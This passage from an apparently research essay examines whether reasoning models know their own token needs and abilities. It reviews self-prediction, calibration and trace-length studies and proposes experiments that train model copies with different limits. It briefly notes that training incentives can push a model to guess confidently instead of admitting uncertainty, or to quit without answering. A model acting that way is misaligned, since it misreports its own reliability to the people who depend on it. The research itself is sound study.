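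Other penalties, such as a deduction for every token, give a model a reason to stop. With a penalty like Kimi K3's, an attempt that stops without an answer can score better than one that exceeds the budget.

The habit could also come from the training text. People rarely write out a thousand nearly identical steps, so a model trained on their writing may abbreviate too, without any sense of its own limits. This would explain the Tower of Hanoi results, where the answers are long and repetitive, better than it would explain the results for Sonnet 4.5, whose behaviour changed with the size of its context window.

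Researchers could test whether cutoffs cause models to give up by training two copies of a model, one with a limit of 8,000 tokens and the other with 64,000, and then giving both the Tower of Hanoi with a limit higher than either. At 13 tokens per move, an answer takes about 6,600 tokens for 9 disks, 13,300 for 10, 53,000 for 12 and 106,000 for 13. If the models had learned their limits from cutoffs, the first copy should start giving up at 10 disks and the second at 13, and stating the higher limit in the prompt should make both continue. If both gave up at the same number of disks, their training limits would be a very unlikely cause.

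## Whether the estimates concern the problem or the model

A model that forecasts 12,000 tokens for an olympiad problem and 300 for a grade-school one may be using information about itself, or only the fact that olympiad problems take longer. The number of tokens needed depends on both the problem and the model, so an accurate forecast doesn't show which kind of information the model used.

In psychology, metacognition is the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, found no agreed definition of the term for language models, and they cite studies both for and against models having it. For token limits, it is enough to ask the narrower question of whether the estimate would change if the model changed and the problem stayed the same.

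### A self-model or a fitted rule

A model could estimate a length by combining the features of the problem with some representation of what it can do, which would be a self-model. Or training could fit a rule that maps the features of a problem directly to a length. The rule would suit this particular model without representing it.

A cook's chart of baking times works like a fitted rule. If the cook has corrected it over the years for an oven that runs cold, the times are right for that oven, but the chart doesn't show how cold the oven runs. With a new oven, every time on the chart would be wrong. A cook who knew that the old oven ran 20 degrees cold could correct all of them at once.

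The best argument for a self-model is that one weakness affects many kinds of problem. A model that often slips in multiplication needs extra checking in physics, geometry and accounting. If it represented that weakness once, it could choose a suitable reasoning length in all three subjects, and in new kinds of problem that involve multiplication. With a fitted rule, it would have to learn each adjustment separately. Reinforcement learning also keeps changing the model's abilities, so a representation that is easy to update becomes more valuable. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, expected reasoning models to develop something like this, because knowing which techniques they can carry out helps them solve problems.

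The argument for a fitted rule is that training involves only one model at any moment. While that model's abilities stay fixed, the number of tokens it needs depends only on the problem. The model is never trained to predict what another model would need, so it earns no extra reward for separating the problem's contribution from its own. When its abilities improve, the same updates can adjust the rule, since both are in the same weights. A fitted rule is also the simpler explanation of much of the evidence so far. For example, a regression on the words of the question achieved about half of a probe's improvement on grade-school problems.

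No test of one unchanging model on familiar problems can therefore decide the matter, however accurate its forecasts are. The two accounts differ in what they predict after a change:

| Change | With a self-model | With a fitted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Further training halves the tokens the model needs for geometry, from 4,000 to 2,000 | Its forecasts fall towards 2,000 without any training on forecasts | Its forecasts stay near 4,000 until training corrects them |
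| Someone damages the model's arithmetic | Its forecasts rise wherever arithmetic matters | Its forecasts stay about the same |
| The prompt states that the limit is now 32,000 tokens instead of 8,000 | It expects more success only on problems that need between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens | It expects about as much success as before, or more on every problem |

In an intermediate case, a model might estimate length by running a rough version of its own solution internally before writing anything. It would then have no stored description of its abilities, but its estimates would still change with those abilities, because the same weights produce both the solution and the estimate. This would be about as much of a problem as a self-model for a design meant to keep a solver from having information about itself.

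### Predicting oneself better than another model can

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, devised a test for knowledge that only the model itself has. If a model forecasts its own behaviour from outside evidence alone, another capable model with the same evidence should forecast it equally well. If the first model still does better, it has privileged self-knowledge.

The researchers fine-tuned a model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, with the true answers. Examples included what the second character of its answer would be and whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They then fine-tuned a different model on the same number of questions about the first model. They tested both on kinds of task that neither had trained on, without letting them reason in writing before answering.

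Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the advantage can't be due to one model simply being better at forecasting. GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. However, GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

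In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the model by fine-tuning the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. This also altered its behaviour on other prompts. The fine-tuning included no new questions about the model itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and the old behaviour in 21.7%. A rule fitted to its earlier behaviour would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

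These models are now old, but the test applies to any pair of models. Before fine-tuning, they did little better than a program that always gives the most common answer, so a poor forecast from a model not trained to forecast may only mean that it hasn't learned to report the information it has. A fair comparison also has to train both forecasters equally, which Ouyang and colleagues did not do when they compared agents with TokenCast.

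The result probably doesn't extend to length. The models succeeded in predicting properties that they could settle with their first word or two. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model internally computes the start of its answer and then derives the property from it. Their models failed on properties that seem to require simulating a longer text, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. The length of an 8,000-token solution depends on the whole text, and a model can't run through 8,000 tokens internally before it writes the first one, so any privileged knowledge of length would have to come from something coarser than a full simulation.

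### Twenty models and a shared scale of difficulty

Moran and Whiting looked for self-knowledge in a larger set of 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model whether it could solve particular problems and compared its yes-or-no answers with its results. The six benchmarks covered factual recall, general knowledge, law, two levels of mathematics and scientific programming. The study measures confidence rather than token counts, but here too a judgement may concern the problem or the model.

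On factual questions, a single scale of difficulty shared by all the models explained most of their confidence. When two models disagreed about a question, the one that was generally more confident nearly always answered yes. The models therefore seem to have ranked the questions in much the same order and differed mainly in the level of difficulty at which they switched from yes to no. On a set of general-knowledge questions adapted from SQuAD, one shared factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence.

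Models that share a scale could still give estimates that partly reflect their own abilities, so Moran and Whiting also compared the models in pairs. Suppose Claude predicts that it can answer a question and Gemini predicts that it can't. If these predictions reflect each model's own abilities, Claude should be right and Gemini wrong more often than the reverse. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if differences in confidence always match differences in performance and 0 if the two are unrelated. It averaged 0.037 on the SQuAD questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics.

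Even these small values may not reflect self-knowledge. A weak model that predicts failure on every question will look well calibrated next to a strong one, without assessing individual questions. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH, a set of competition problems.

The correlation there had a different explanation. It was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, where its median was 0.129, and was not significant between two reasoning models. The reasoning models were often solving the problem in their chain of thought and then reporting whether they had succeeded. Answering this way gives information about the model, but it uses the tokens that a forecast is meant to save. During an ordinary attempt, the model is working on the problem anyway, so it can learn how hard the problem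 is for it as it goes, without having known in advance.

In six of seven comparisons, the average of all the models' answers also predicted a given model's success better than that model's own answers over 20 repetitions. The seventh was practically a tie. For Claude 3 Haiku on the SQuAD questions, the group's average ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong 75% of the time, compared with 62% for the model's own answers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging over many models cancels their individual errors, so the average could predict better even if each model knew a little about itself. A more informative test would check whether adding a model's own answer to the group's improves the prediction.

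*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in more than 20 models, whose estimates of how hard exam questions are for students agreed more with one another than with real students' results. The estimates were also almost useless for predicting the models' own mistakes. But the study gave the models the correct answers and asked about students, so this second result is weak evidence about self-knowledge.

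We would expect models that learned fitted rules from similar text to share scales. But shared scales don't settle whether estimates of length concern the problem or the model. Models differ greatly in how much they write, and a model could have learned that it tends to write a lot without having learned which problems it can solve. Moran and Whiting's method would treat that information as part of the model's threshold.

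Reinforcement learning may work against a model's self-knowledge. Admitting uncertainty earns no more than a wrong answer, and a confident guess is sometimes right, so the model has an incentive to guess. Counting cutoffs as failures creates the same incentive.

### Models trained to report what they know

The evidence is different when training rewards accurate self-reports. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answer. A model earned one point for a right answer and another for a self-report that matched the outcome. The training program made many randomly altered copies of the model, scored each, and moved the model's weights towards those of the highest-scoring copies.

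To measure self-knowledge, they compared how often a model says yes on questions it gets right (the hit rate) with how often it says yes on questions it gets wrong (the false-alarm rate):

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that answers yes equally often whether it gets the question right or wrong scores 0. One that answers yes on 69% of the questions it gets right and 31% of those it gets wrong scores about 1.

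The choice of measure matters because a model that gets most questions right can look self-aware by always answering yes. Gemini 3 Flash's self-reports matched the outcome 91% of the time, the highest of any model, but it also got 93% of the questions right. By the study's figures, it answered yes on about 97% of the questions it got right and about 88% of those it got wrong, so its $d'$ was only 0.68.

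Training raised the score of Qwen2.5-3B from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no such training. Park and colleagues report that the gains carried over to other question sets and languages. This makes memorized answers an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the models learned about themselves. If the same questions tend to be hard for all models, a model could score well by learning to answer "no" when a question is obscure.

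A control with invented facts addresses this objection. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, then used only ordinary trivia to train it to report whether it knew an answer. Its $d'$ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 before the self-report training to 0.65 after it. An outside model could not predict from the text of a fictional question whether this model had learned the answer, so the self-reports must have drawn on information in the model's own weights, even if only a trace of having seen the question before. Teaching two copies opposite halves of the facts would strengthen the evidence, because each copy's reports should then match the half it was taught.

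This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn to report facts about itself that the problem doesn't reveal. But it required rewarding the reports themselves, and the task was simple recall. Park and colleagues point out that success in reasoning depends on a series of steps whose outcomes are hard to foresee. A model that can tell whether it has learned a name may still be unable to predict that a proof will take 12,000 tokens.

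### Whether length follows difficulty or success

The length of a model's response is a kind of estimate, and people often treat it as a measure of how hard the model found the problem. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mazes, where the amount of work has an exact definition. It measured a maze's difficulty by the number of steps taken by A\*, a search algorithm that always continues from the position with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal.

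A small language model trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a written log of A\*'s search, found a correct path in 80% of new mazes from the same generator. The length of its logs on these mazes roughly followed the length of A\*'s. On mazes from a generator that produces a different structure, the two lengths were no longer related. The model solved only 5 of 100 grids with no walls, which should be trivial, and on some of them it wrote until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

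A fitted rule fails in this way, and the failure shows that length can follow difficulty on familiar problems even when the model has no general estimate of difficulty. It is weaker evidence about reasoning models, because the maze model was trained only to imitate A\* logs. It was never rewarded for reaching the goal, so training didn't push it to adapt its length to its own abilities. The length of an A\* log also isn't the number of tokens this model needs.

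Results from reasoning models suggest otherwise. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested whether right answers tend to have shorter reasoning than wrong ones. For OpenThinker2-32B, a randomly chosen right answer had shorter reasoning than a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, averaged over ten datasets. This made length about as good a signal of correctness as the model's stated confidence. If length tracks success, it seems to contain information about the model as well as the problem.

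Devic and colleagues tested whether difficulty explains the result, because hard problems lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers. Among problems that GPT-4o rated as similarly difficult, length still predicted correctness better than chance. They also tested whether GRPO causes the effect by dividing by length. Training a 7B model with ordinary GRPO raised the average from 55.8% to 58.5%, and training it with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by length, raised it to 59.1%. The division is therefore not the main cause, although both gains are small.

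*ShorterBetter* (2025) makes a stricter comparison by holding the problem constant. It reports ten attempts by each of two distilled models at each of 150 mathematics problems, leaving out problems that a model always or never solved. On the same problem, wrong attempts were on average 5,541 tokens longer than right ones for the 1.5B model and 5,910 tokens longer for the 7B model. A rule that set length from the problem alone could not produce this difference.

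But a model can also write more when an attempt goes badly without forecasting anything, if it simply stops after checking an answer. Devic and colleagues found that length closely follows the number of words such as "maybe" and "wait", at which the text could easily have continued differently. Length produced this way reflects how the attempt went and is known only when the attempt ends, which is too late to help a model decide whether to start on a long method. *U-Space* (2026) also finds that the lengths of right and wrong attempts overlap too much for length to reliably show whether any single answer is right.

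It is also unclear whether reasoning training creates the signal, as Devic and colleagues conclude. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared four reasoning models with four others, including two Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off. On MATH-500, length separated right from wrong answers about equally well in both groups, with averages of 87.2% and 87.8%. Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training, scored highest. Althoubi attributes the disagreement to question type. Devic and colleagues used mostly knowledge and multiple-choice questions, on which the length of ordinary answers hardly varies, whereas mathematics problems produce a wide range of lengths in any model.

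The maze results and the trace-length results are compatible because Palod and colleagues compared length with the work an ideal algorithm would do, while Devic and colleagues compared it with whether the model was right. The maze model sometimes wrote the most on easy grids that it failed to solve, which means long output could be a warning sign there too. Both sets of results would make sense if models learn a rule that fits familiar problems and tend to keep writing until something looks finished.

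### Two copies trained with different limits

The cross-prediction test could settle the question for token limits if the two models differed only in the limit. Researchers would train two copies of one distilled reasoning model on the same problems for the same number of steps, one with a limit of 8,000 tokens and the other with a limit of 32,000. Attempts cut off at the limit would count as failures, and the prompt would mention neither number. The researchers would then sample many attempts from each copy on new problems, with a generous token allowance, and record how long the attempts were and how many succeeded within each limit.

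Next, each copy would learn to forecast both its own results and the other copy's, from equal numbers of examples. It would have to make each forecast without a chain of thought, because otherwise it could try the problem first. As in *Looking Inward*, the researchers should measure each copy's behaviour after it has learned to forecast, since that training may change how it solves problems.

With invented numbers, privileged self-knowledge would look like this. Each cell gives the average error of the forecasts in tokens.

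| Forecaster | Length of the 8K copy's attempts | Length of the 32K copy's attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 8K copy | 900 | 3,400 |
| 32K copy | 1,300 | 2,500 |

The comparison has to go down each column, because the 8K copy writes less, which makes its token counts easier to predict. In this example, each copy predicts its own token counts better than the other copy does. If both rows were the same, the forecasts would probably concern the problem, or habits that both copies inherited from the original model.

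That inheritance is the main weakness of the design. Llama and GPT-4o are very different models, but these copies would be closely related, so each could predict the other quite well by predicting itself. Adding a forecaster from another model family would help, since it would not share their habits. It would also help to concentrate on problems where the ratio between the copies' output lengths is unusual. If the 32K copy typically writes 2.5 times as much as the other, a forecaster can learn that ratio from the examples. The ratio would be less useful for predicting a problem on which both copies write 5,000 tokens, or one on which they write 3,000 and 15,000.

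Forecasts of success matter more for a token limit than forecasts of length. The 32K copy will be able to solve some problems that the 8K copy can't, and the 8K copy's forecasts on those problems would show whether it recognizes what it can't finish within its limit. As some precedent, Binder and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, which found some evidence that a model judges its own knowledge better than a second model does after training on the same data.

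An advantage in self-prediction wouldn't show that cutoffs caused it, because the original model might have the same advantage. The original should get the same forecasting training and take the same test. If cutoffs teach a model about its limits, the 8K copy should have a larger advantage than the original, mainly in forecasting whether an attempt will succeed within 8,000 tokens.

Finally, the researchers could raise the 8K copy's limit to 32,000 tokens and continue training it on problems, without any more training in forecasting. Its attempts should get longer, as they did for He and colleagues' model. Its forecasts would stay near the old lengths if they came from a fitted rule, but would get longer too if they came from a self-model or an internal trial run. To support either of the latter explanations, the forecasts would have to rise most on the problems where the attempts had grown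 most, because the new training might make the model write larger numbers everywhere.
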